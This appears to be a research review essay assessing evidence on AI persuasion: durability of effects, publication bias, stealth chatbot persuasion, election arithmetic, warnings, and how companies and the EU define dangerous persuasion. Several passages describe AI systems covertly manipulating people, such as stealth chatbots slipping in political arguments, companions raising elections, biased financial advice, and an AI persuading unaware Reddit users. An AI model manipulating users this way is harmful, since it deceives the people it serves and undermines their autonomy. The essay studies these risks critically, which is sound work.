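A follow-up that finds no significant drop can be as easy to misread as a study that finds no significant effect. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI made people readier to accept that they might be wrong, and that 102% of the effect remained after 14 days. The immediate effect was 0.187 on the study's scale, and the 95% interval for the change over two weeks ran from a loss of 0.091 to a gain of 0.092. The best estimate is that none of the effect faded. But even with 400 participants, which is more than some studies have, the data can't rule out a loss of nearly half.

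*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up with 47 people after about two weeks; six others had dropped out. The researchers found no significant association between dropout and gender, but a test with six dropouts could hardly have found one. A better check would be whether the chatbot had initially affected the people who left more or less than those who stayed. Two weeks is also a short time to support the word "lasting", since a political effect can lose more than half its size in four weeks, and the researchers themselves call for follow-ups over months or years.

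### When a brief effect is enough

Some decisions are final within minutes. When Claude persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence to Save the Children, the charity kept the money even if the donors changed their minds the next day. Similarly, a voter persuaded in the queue at a polling station only needs to stay persuaded until they have marked the ballot. If about 40% of the effect remains after a month, conversations on the eve of an election would have roughly two and a half times as much effect on the vote as the same conversations a month earlier. A brief change of mind can also have lasting consequences if it leads someone to set up a monthly donation or sign a contract.

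Durability matters more when the harm depends on many later decisions. A person who comes to distrust vaccines will refuse the next one only if the distrust lasts, and a government that wants to shift public opinion on a war needs the shift to persist as people see more news. For harms like these, the 1.9-point effect after ten months is a better guide than the 12.9-point effect after ten minutes.

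Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether their fundraising effect carried over to a new decision. About four and a half months later, they gave people another £1 bonus and asked how much they wanted to donate. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations. The estimated gap between them was 1.4 pence in AI's favor (interval −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 pence at first.

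The test can't establish that generosity fades faster than opinion. AI's lead over humans in changing political opinions shrank to about 27% of its original size over a longer period. If its lead on donations had shrunk by the same proportion, it would have been 4 pence, which is inside the interval. Some people may also have felt that they had already done their share, in which case the first conversation could have reduced their second donation. Even if the effect on later giving faded, people had still given the money the first time.

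### Repeated conversations

All the persuasive effects in the table come from one-off attempts or a few conversations on different issues. People use chatbots repeatedly, so the effect of one conversation might not fade before the next. The combined effect would depend heavily on the shape of the decay curve.

Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation on the same issue every month. Each adds 10 points, and 40% of that remains a month later. If decay is exponential, so that the person keeps 40% of whatever has built up each month, the total soon levels off. Measured a month after the latest conversation, it approaches:

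lasting effect = 10 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 6.7 points

Further conversations would never raise it. Suppose instead that 15% of each effect is permanent and the rest halves every 17 days, as in the curve above. One conversation still leaves 4 points after a month, so a single follow-up couldn't distinguish the two cases. But after 12 conversations, the permanent parts alone would add up to 18 points, and the total would be more than 20.

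The second figure is almost certainly too high for real people. Later conversations would repeat old arguments, and someone who already agrees can't be moved much further. People may also learn to distrust a persuader, as some quiz takers did with Claude. Still, the example shows why a small effect that remains after ten months shouldn't be dismissed as harmless. If it is permanent and further conversations can add to it, it matters more than the much larger effect that disappears in the first few weeks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues name whether effects build up this way as a question for future research. Kalla's eight-week experiment tested repetition, but only of stealth persuasion.

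## Are the published results a fair sample?

Researchers tend to write up striking results, and journals tend to publish them. A team that finds no effect may not write a paper, and if it does, a journal may reject it. As a result, published studies show larger effects, on average, than the full set of studies researchers ran, a distortion called publication bias.

### How selection inflates an effect

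Suppose an AI really does change opinions, but only by 0.1 standard deviations (d = 0.1). Many teams test it, each with 100 people in a treated group and 100 in a control group. Chance makes their estimates vary, and the standard error measures by how much:

standard error of d ≈ √(2 / people per group) = √(2 / 100) = 0.14

By the usual standard, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.28 here. A team that estimated the true effect of 0.1 exactly would have to report no significant effect. About one team in ten gets a significant positive result, and every such result overestimates the effect. These estimates average 0.34, more than three times the true effect, though nobody has cheated or made a mistake. If teams also published a tenth of their non-significant results, the published average would still be 0.21.

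The next table repeats the calculation for larger studies of the same effect.

| People per group | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate | Studies that reach it | Average of those estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 11% | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 61% | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | over 99% | 0.10 |

With 5,000 people per group, almost every study finds the effect, so publishing only the significant ones changes almost nothing. Selection also distorts estimates less when the true effect is large. If it were 0.36, the size of Kalla's overt effect, 72% of studies with 100 people per group would find it, and the estimates from those 72% would average 0.43. Claims about small effects from small studies, such as the benefit of personalizing a message, are the most likely to be exaggerated.

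### Pooling the AI studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Researchers search for every study that meets their criteria, convert the results to a common unit and average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Hölbling and colleagues used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study:

weight of a study = 1 / (standard error² + τ²)

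Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects, so it measures how much they differ, which is called heterogeneity. When τ is large, small and large studies get almost equal weight. I² is an estimate of the share of variation among the results that reflects real differences rather than chance.

In a meta-analysis of 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, AI's average advantage over human persuaders was 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09) in Hedges' g, which is d with a slight correction for small samples. I² was 76%, so most of the variation between estimates seems to be real. I² doesn't show how large the differences are, but the published figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of roughly 0.1. If that is right, AI's true advantage ranges from about −0.2 in some settings to +0.2 in others, so AI could clearly beat people in one kind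 of test and clearly lose in another even though the average is near zero.

Published studies can also be missing from an average. Hölbling and colleagues found eleven studies with a suitable design, but their average leaves out four that didn't report the necessary statistics and whose authors didn't supply enough data when asked.

### Two tests for missing studies

Egger's test checks whether studies' results are related to their precision. Researchers plot each estimate against its standard error, fit a line and test whether it slopes. Without selection, small studies scatter widely but evenly around the same average as large ones, and the line is roughly flat. If only significant studies are published, the small ones show larger effects. In the table above, the average published estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.34 as the standard error rises from 0.02 to 0.14, a slope of about 2.

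Trim-and-fill is a way to adjust an average for studies that seem to be missing because the plot of results is lopsided. A computer estimates how many extreme results on one side of the average have no counterpart on the other, sets them aside and recalculates the average. It repeats this until the number of unmatched results stops changing. Then it puts those results back, adds an invented mirror image of each to stand in for a missing study, and averages everything.

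Hölbling and colleagues got different results from the two tests. Egger's test found a significant slope (p = .018), while trim-and-fill added no studies. This can happen because a single extreme and imprecise estimate can tilt Egger's line but hardly affects trim-and-fill, which mostly counts and ranks results. The plot contained such an estimate, which came from the debates in which GPT-4 had its opponent's personal details and was based on only 300 participants.

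Hölbling and colleagues think the large effect probably came from personalization, attribute the slope to heterogeneity and the small number of estimates, and conclude that the risk of publication bias is low. A small study can find a large effect because it did something different, but selection for significant results would produce the same pattern. With 150 people per group, a comparison is significant only if the estimate is above about 0.23. The data fit both explanations, so I² and the two tests don't show whether the risk is low.

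Twelve estimates are too few for either test to rule much out. The usual advice is not to run them with fewer than ten, and real differences between studies make a gap in the plot harder to recognize. Both tests also assume that selection favors one direction, but in a comparison of AI with people, a win for either side is more interesting than a tie. If ties went unpublished, the plot would stay symmetrical and the average would stay near zero. The only sign would be an inflated I², which researchers would probably mistake for real heterogeneity.

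### An average over old models

Even with no publication bias, the 0.02 figure would not describe a conversation with a current AI system. Of the 12 estimates, five are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four for GPT-4 and three for Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 concern a single written message. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since found newer models to be more persuasive than every group of people they tested.

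The human-made material in the average is just as varied. Nearly half the participants come from Chen and colleagues' comparisons with a video and advertisements, while others read propaganda articles or short messages about vaccination.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of model, the format and the subject explained the differences between studies. No factor had a significant effect on its own. In a combined analysis, the three factors explained 82% of the variation, and conversations were much more persuasive than single messages. However, that analysis estimated six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns. Its starting value, an AI advantage of 0.44, describes conversations with GPT-4 about health, a combination none of the studies tested. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4.

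A second meta-analysis of the same question got a different answer. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out a meta-analysis by itself, in this case in half an hour and for about $1.50. The system pooled 20 estimates from eight studies and found a statistically significant AI advantage of 0.14 (0.06 to 0.23). Egger's test was significant again (p = .006). Five of the eight studies were also in the original meta-analysis, but the system accepted a wider range of comparison messages and included one study that measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages persuaded them.

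Taherinezhad and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original meta-analysis, call the results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. By that standard, any average between −0.18 and 0.22 would count as similar to the original, even if AI did clearly worse or clearly better. A better conclusion is that an average of so few studies depends heavily on which ones are included.

A larger meta-analysis doesn't solve this problem. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was about as persuasive as people overall, less effective at changing what people intended to do, and not significantly different in its effects on perceptions, attitudes or behavior. The paper appeared less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, so most of its experiments must have tested earlier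 technology. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. Both meta-analyses found an average difference near zero, but they mostly cover different technology, so the two results don't confirm each other.

### The precedent of nudges

Research on nudges, such as reminders and default options, shows how much selection can matter. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43. Two groups of critics reanalyzed the data that year, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022). The table shows how much the average depends on the correction.

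| Analysis | Average d |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, no correction | 0.43 |
| Same team, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Same team, assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, trim-and-fill | 0.08 |
| Same team, only studies with adequate statistical power | 0.07 |
| Same team, model of selective publication | −0.01 |
| Maier and colleagues, all estimates | 0.04 |
| Same team, most precise estimate from each study | 0.11 |

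Maier and colleagues combined several models of how selection might work, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. They also note that the slope in Egger's test was 2.10, about as steep as in the invented example where only significant results are published.

DellaVigna and Linos (2020) measured selection more directly in *RCTs to Scale*. They obtained the results of every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioral research to public services. In 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

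The academic trials had a median of 484 people per nudge, compared with 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that an academic trial with no significant result had only about a 10% chance of publication. Only 16 of the nudge units' 126 trials had become academic papers, and these included a disproportionate number of significant results.

In 2020, DellaVigna and Linos thought selective publication could explain the whole gap between 8.7 and 1.4. In the version of their paper published two years later, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

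### Objections to the correction

Some critics think neither 0.43 nor 0.04 means anything. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked up some of the most extreme results that Mertens and colleagues had pooled. In one study, cafeteria customers ate more pasta when the portions were larger (d = 3.08). One of that study's authors told Simmons and colleagues it had nothing to do with nudging.

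In another study, bedtime reminders had no significant effect on sleep across all 46 teenagers, but had a significant effect among the 20 who were white. The meta-analysis included only the result for those 20, which created a selection problem that the original paper didn't have. Simmons and colleagues add that selection can hide large effects, because researchers may not bother to test a nudge that obviously works.

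Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that they would now add "overall" to their title, because they had found the evidence for an average effect inconclusive and some nudges probably do work. They still defend the average as the best guess about a nudge chosen at random, and estimate that only 21.5% of nudges have an effect above 0.3 after correction.

A more technical objection is that the corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. A curve centered near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, so the models estimate that many negative results are missing. But perhaps few nudges backfire, most do very little and a few work well. The published data would then look much the same, and the true average would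 be above zero.

This objection seriously weakens the case for any particular corrected average. Replication Index's alternative is less convincing. It reports that the positive effects in the corrected models still average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But an average of positive effects must be positive. If true effects were centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive ones would average 0.24.

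The nudge units' figure of 1.4 points includes all their trials, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about missing studies. It is the best evidence that journal results made nudges look more effective to governments than they were, though nobody can say exactly how much of the gap was due to selection. Shrinking the AI persuasion results by the same factor would be a mistake, because the main AI experiments are larger than the typical academic nudge trial and many report larger effects.

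### Selection within a study

Egger's test and trim-and-fill compare studies with one another, so they can't detect selection inside a single study. Suppose a team writes 20 prompts telling an AI how to persuade. Each one truly moves opinion by 5 points, and the team measures each effect with a standard error of 2 points. The prompt that looks best will, on average, seem to move opinion by 8.7 points:

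expected best result = true effect + 1.87 × standard error = 5 + 1.87 × 2 = 8.7

The largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the team reports only this prompt, readers see one impressive study. Testing the prompt again on new people would give about 5.

Looking for the best prompt is legitimate, because someone who wanted to manipulate people would do the same. The prompt can also make a real difference. Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* reports that prompting and additional training mattered more than a model's size or personalization in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. To avoid inflating the effect, researchers can choose the prompt in one experiment and measure its effect in another. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues took their AI's strategy from an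 earlier experiment, so that choice did not inflate their 13.9-point effect. In the choice-steering competition, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two nearly identical versions of their winning rule, which scored 70.4% and 69.2% with different participants. The similar scores suggest that selecting the winner did not inflate its result much either.

The same problem arises with models, issues and outcomes. A team that tests 19 models can put the most persuasive one in its headline, and a team that pilots several issues can keep the one on which people change their minds most easily. With six independent outcomes and no true effect on any, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured six outcomes in their first petition experiment, analyzed all of them, and repeated the analysis leaving out one issue at a time. Such a check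 can reveal that a result depends partly on a single petition, as the one for charity clicks did.

AI companies can also test persuasion privately. A company might publish a test that makes its model look impressive or its safety work look thorough, and withhold one that would alarm regulators. This could bias the published results in either direction, and outsiders can't correct for it without knowing how many tests were run. 87% of the nudge units' trials had never appeared in a paper before the units opened their records to DellaVigna and Linos. None of the AI studies described here draws on a comparable record from a developer.

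News coverage filters the results further. An editor will probably choose "AI is six times as persuasive as people" over "AI does about as well as a leaflet." Some results, such as the figures from the Reddit experiment, spread without formal publication.

### Preregistration and large samples

Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan of its hypotheses, outcomes, sample size and analysis before they see the data. Readers can then check whether the team reported every planned outcome or only the most flattering one. If the registry is public, they can also notice a study that was never published.

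Many of the main AI persuasion studies were preregistered. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues preregistered the statistical models for all three of their experiments on opinions. Salvi and colleagues preregistered their debates with GPT-4, Liu and colleagues their quiz, and Lin and colleagues their election experiments. Argyle and colleagues preregistered the two experiments described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

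A more recent example is *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT corrected participants' misconceptions about economic policy, and a warning that it was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%. By contrast, DellaVigna and Linos found no preregistered trials among the 26 from academic journals.

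Samples in AI research are often large as well. The studies by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues; Chen, Kalla and Le; and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues each had more than 14,000 participants. Selecting significant results could hardly have inflated their main effects, which are many times larger than their standard errors. Smaller studies deserve more suspicion. Sabour and colleagues had about 40 people per group, and in a simple comparison of two groups that size, only estimates above about 0.44 standard deviations are significant.

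Preregistration doesn't prevent mistakes. Salvi and colleagues preregistered their study and still had to correct the comparison behind their claim about personalization. A plan for one experiment also doesn't show how many prompts a team discarded in earlier tests. And a team can preregister a poor baseline and then measure the difference from it very precisely.

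## Do effects measured in experiments appear in everyday use?

Researchers paid most of the people in these experiments to complete a conversation with a persuasive AI. In everyday use, the same people could ignore a campaign's message, close the chat or never mention politics, so a 14-point effect on paid participants might shrink to almost nothing.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Of the studies described here, Kalla's comes closest to testing whether effects appear in everyday use, because the stealth chatbot discussed the economic policy only when it came up naturally.

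Stealth persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the overt conversation. With 3,160 people in three groups of equal size and no dropouts, a simple comparison of two groups has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09. By that rough calculation, the stealth effect could be from −0.05 to 0.12, and the overt effect from 0.27 to 0.45. On the yes-or-no question, where the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, the margin is about 4 points. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow these intervals. Stealth persuasion may therefore have had no effect or a modest one, but chance can't explain the gap between the two methods.

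Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This seems right for a chatbot that has to wait for politics to come up. It is less clear whether it holds for other kinds of influence, since the experiment tested one policy and one stealthy approach.

### Why the stealth chatbot did so little

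People may rarely have raised the policy, so that many never saw the arguments. The arguments may have been weaker, because a chatbot can't argue one side of a question for ten paragraphs without being conspicuous. Or people may have skimmed past a political aside while seeking help with something else.

People from the same pool changed their views on the same policy a lot when a chatbot openly tried to persuade them, so the stealth result can't be explained by unusually stubborn participants or a policy on which nobody changes their mind. But the stealth and overt conditions differed in exposure, arguments and attention, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered.

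A simple division shows how much depends on exposure. Suppose the stealth chatbot affected only the people who discussed the policy with it:

effect per exposed person = average effect / share exposed

If everyone discussed the policy, the effect per exposed person was 0.034, about a tenth of the overt effect. If only 9% did, it was 0.034 / 0.09, or about 0.38, and the stealth arguments worked as well as the overt ones on the people who saw them.

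A company could overcome low exposure by having its chatbot raise the subject, or by choosing one that people ask about every day. It could do much less about users who ignore political asides.

Chat logs can show how often the policy came up, but comparing people who raised it often with people who rarely did would be misleading, because the first group probably already cared more about politics. A better test would add two randomly assigned groups. In one, the stealth chatbot would raise the policy itself every week, which would show the effect of more exposure. In the other, people would have a conversation devoted to the policy, but with arguments as mild as the stealth chatbot's. Comparing that group with the overt one would show how much the strength of the arguments mattered.

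Timing may also have contributed. An argument from the first week had almost two months to fade, while the overt conversation came at the end. In other experiments, about half of an effect disappeared within five weeks.

### Reach, engagement and effect

Chen and colleagues base their analysis on a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller: voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Experiments with paid participants measure only the second step. A simple model includes both:

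people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect per engaged person

Suppose 4 million people vote in a state election and the winner leads by 10,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the winner to the loser narrows the lead by two, so 5,001 switches would reverse the result. The table applies the model to four ways of using AI on the loser's behalf.

| Method | People reached | Share who engage | Effect | Votes switched |
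|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation with every voter | 4,000,000 | 100% | 5 pp | 200,000 |
| Text messages from a campaign's AI | 2,000,000 | 1.7% | 5 pp | 1,700 |
| Stealth arguments in a popular chatbot | 1,000,000 | included in effect | 1 pp | 10,000 |
| Companion chatbot that brings up the election | 100,000 | 50% | 5 pp | 2,500 |

The 5 percentage points are the effect that remained five weeks after the first experiment by Chen and colleagues. The 1.7% comes from a 2026 campaign, the 1 percentage point comes from Kalla, and the other numbers are invented. Kalla's figure already averages over users who never raised the subject, so multiplying it by the share who engage would account for those users twice.

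No campaign can achieve the scenario in the first row, though someone who read only about the experiments might imagine it. The text messages fall well short of reversing the result, even though each conversation has five times the effect of eight weeks with the stealth chatbot. The stealth chatbot switches twice as many votes as needed to reverse it. Its effect is also very hard to detect, because an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 1 percentage point.

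However, the table applies an effect on opinions about a policy to votes, which are probably harder to change. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by only 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, a tenth of the 21 points that Kalla's overt conversation achieved on a policy. If stealth persuasion weakens in the same proportion, the chatbot would switch 1,000 votes, too few to change the result. A rival chatbot that favored the other candidate could cancel out even those. So a small effect could decide a close election, but only if it is real, carries over to votes and mostly favors one candidate.

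### The missing influence

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. If every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, the results should be visible by now, and Tadepalli finds hardly any. Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, is also doubtful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

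Much of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the November 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messages would have caused a late swing towards the Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

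This is weak evidence about persuasive conversations. Viewers can't argue with an AI-generated advertisement any more than with an ordinary one, and AI doesn't necessarily make an advertisement more convincing. An election also has no control group. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and the final polls would already have included any voters the advertisements had won over by then. When polls miss by four points for other reasons, they can't be used to detect or rule out a one-point effect.

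Text messages are a better test, because some campaigns used AI to hold real conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, decided to use AI despite being "personally pretty against" it. Campaigns like this one give a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters, and the model can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use it to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds.

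According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbots and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 responses and 170 to 340 long conversations. The response rate for Chen and colleagues' $1 offer on Meta was similarly low, at 0.9%. These two figures are the strongest support for the view that the main limit on AI's influence is getting people's attention.

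The 1.7% response rate also needs a baseline. For a campaign deciding whether to use AI, that baseline is the share of the same voters who would have answered a human volunteer. If that share is also 1.7%, the campaign would get the same response rate with a chatbot and could contact far more people. In the invented election, texting 2 million voters would produce 34,000 responses. If each led to a 14-minute conversation, volunteers would need about 8,000 hours. A campaign using a chatbot wouldn't need those volunteer hours, so a low response rate would be a much smaller obstacle.

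Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five that used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many replied to their own posts because nobody else did. The report is from 2024, when models were less persuasive, and it covers only operations that OpenAI caught, which may have been the clumsiest. Neither limitation is evidence that a more successful operation exists.

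### Influence that nobody is looking for

A lack of evidence for an effect means more when people have looked for one carefully. Someone whose view shifts slightly after a few chats may never notice, and researchers can detect such a shift only by comparing large groups. Kalla made such a comparison for one chatbot and one policy. The effects of social media bots are even harder to assess. Tadepalli doubts that a one-line post from an unknown account has changed anyone's mind, which is plausible but based on impression rather than measurement.

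The Reddit experiment is a partial counterexample, because the AI persuaded people who had not signed up for any study. But they had asked others to challenge their views, so the AI did not have to compete for their attention as it usually would.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) gives real-world impressions more weight than experiments and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what AI can do, because someone with bad intentions can use tactics that research ethics usually rule out, such as having an AI pose as a trauma counselor.

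To support this, Linch compares two results for the model GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own test, the model's arguments ranked around the 78th percentile of human replies from the same Reddit forum, while in the live experiment the AI reached the 98th. The comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI asked contractors to judge the quality of arguments, whereas the live experiment counted changed minds and, as noted earlier, had a weak human baseline.

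### When people come to the chatbot

Getting attention is mainly a problem for persuaders who have to interrupt people. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Social media users also ask AI to join public political debates. A person who asks a chatbot which party would lower their taxes has already given it their attention and probably expects a fair answer.

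Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to learn about recent inflation, to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their finances, to do both, or to do neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. This advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it barely changed their understanding of economic concepts or their explanations of inflation.

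Asking people only what they believed about inflation would have missed most of that influence. The participants came from Prolific, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would seek such advice unprompted. But the AI did not have to win an argument, because people wanted to know what to do. If a company biased its chatbot's financial advice towards its own products, users might follow the advice without feeling that anyone had tried to persuade them.

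Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, could have both a user's attention and their trust. Someone who talks with the same companion every evening gives it hundreds of chances to raise a subject, so it can choose a good moment. In most of the experiments described so far, the persuader was a stranger. No experiment described here has tested whether a long relationship makes persuasion much more effective, or whether the companion's repeated opinions annoy the user and drive them away. The companion chatbot in the table switches too few votes to change the result, but it would switch enough with twice as many users and a slightly larger effect.

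Some persuaders can also get people's attention in other ways. An employer can require staff to use a particular assistant, and a government can require people to use a chatbot to renew a permit. Scammers don't need a high response rate. If they message a million people and 1.7% respond, they have 17,000 conversations and may need only a handful of victims. Low engagement therefore protects elections better than it protects individuals. Tadepalli limits the argument to direct political and social media messages, and explicitly excludes AI that controls what a platform recommends.

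### Action without a change of mind

Influence can also go unnoticed when researchers measure opinions but the effect is on behavior. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, AI's effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. In an exploratory analysis, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who did. This pattern makes sense because someone who already agrees has little room to become more supportive and may only need a push to act.

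The effects on attitudes and on signing also seem to depend on different things. In the first experiment, versions of the AI that people said they learned more from tended to have larger effects on attitudes (a correlation of 0.87), but not on signing (−0.15). The correlations in the second experiment were nearly the same, at 0.85 and −0.16. The choice of strategy also mattered less for signing than for attitudes. In the second experiment, the best of the eight strategies had about 1.5 times as large an effect on signing as the worst, while effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

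Kalla's experiment couldn't detect this kind of mobilization because the stealth chatbot always argued against the user's view. A chatbot that encouraged people to act on views they already held might have affected their behavior more without changing their opinions. Similarly, a campaign that texts its own supporters could raise donations or turnout without changing anyone's mind.

The model of reach and engagement still applies. Suppose a campaign texts 500,000 supporters, 1.7% engage, and the conversation raises the share of them who sign a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The campaign gains about 1,700 signatures, or one for every 300 people it contacted. Signing an online petition takes only a minute or two, so fewer people would probably do something harder, such as voting on a rainy day. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they paid people to engage and that the actions took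 little effort. They suggest that a persuader's main obstacle may be getting people to engage, not finding the right technique, which is close to Simon's view.

### What warnings do

Everyday users may also be more or less suspicious than the participants in an experiment. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI that tried to change their views. The first covered housing policy, and the second covered 15 topics from a long-running election survey. Some participants read the warning beforehand.

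The warning reduced the change in people's views by an average of 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference. Orchinik and Rand state that these are the only experiments their team has run on such warnings and political persuasion, so they have no unpublished failed experiments on the subject.

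The size of the reduction depends on how it is measured. On a 0 to 100 scale, views moved by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and the warning reduced that change by an average of 2.1 points, or 25%. Both this figure and the 48% are fair descriptions of the same experiments. They differ because the 48% is an average of percentage reductions calculated separately for each subject, and views moved much further on some subjects than on others.

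Regression to the mean complicates both figures. The AI usually argued against the person's first answer, so some of the 8.4 points may be drift that no warning could prevent. If the warning reduced the total change from 8 points to 6, and 2 points were drift in both cases, persuasion would have fallen from 6 points to 4, a reduction of a third rather than a quarter. People who had just read a warning may also have been reluctant to admit that the AI had changed their mind, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

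Other warnings have had less effect. In the e-book study by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about a sixth of the persuasive chatbot's advantage over the neutral one. The warning about political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%. Participants in experiments also read a warning once, just before the conversation. People will probably pay little attention to a notice that appears above every chat for months.

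Telling people that they are talking with an AI is a different kind of disclosure, and it may not help. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot present itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others. Its effect on attitudes was the same in both groups, with a difference of 0.00 on the five-point scale and an interval of about 0.06 either way. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect. A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI might therefore do little to limit persuasion unless it also required them to disclose their purpose. A company running a stealth chatbot would also have a strong incentive to break the rule.

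## How do developers and regulators decide that a model is dangerously persuasive?

Companies that build AI models test them for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some companies have treated persuasion as one of these capabilities. A company defines a dangerous level of the capability, runs a test, compares the result with a baseline and decides whether the model is close enough to that level to need safeguards. The table shows how three companies and the EU have handled these steps.

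| Who | Dangerous level | Test | Comparator | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, since 2025 | Substantial, systematic change in beliefs and behavior, leading to severe harm | Experiment with people | Information cards | Experts' judgment, after an alert threshold |
| OpenAI, 2023–2025 | Top level: can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest | Graders rate written arguments | Replies by Reddit users | OpenAI's judgment; it called results above the 95th percentile superhuman |
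| Anthropic, 2024 | None | Experiment with people | Arguments written by people | Nothing |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer | A measurable tier set by the developer |

### Google's exploratory level

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the harmful manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition sets no numerical threshold for how much beliefs must change, in how many people, or for how long. Google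 calls the level exploratory and expects it may change.

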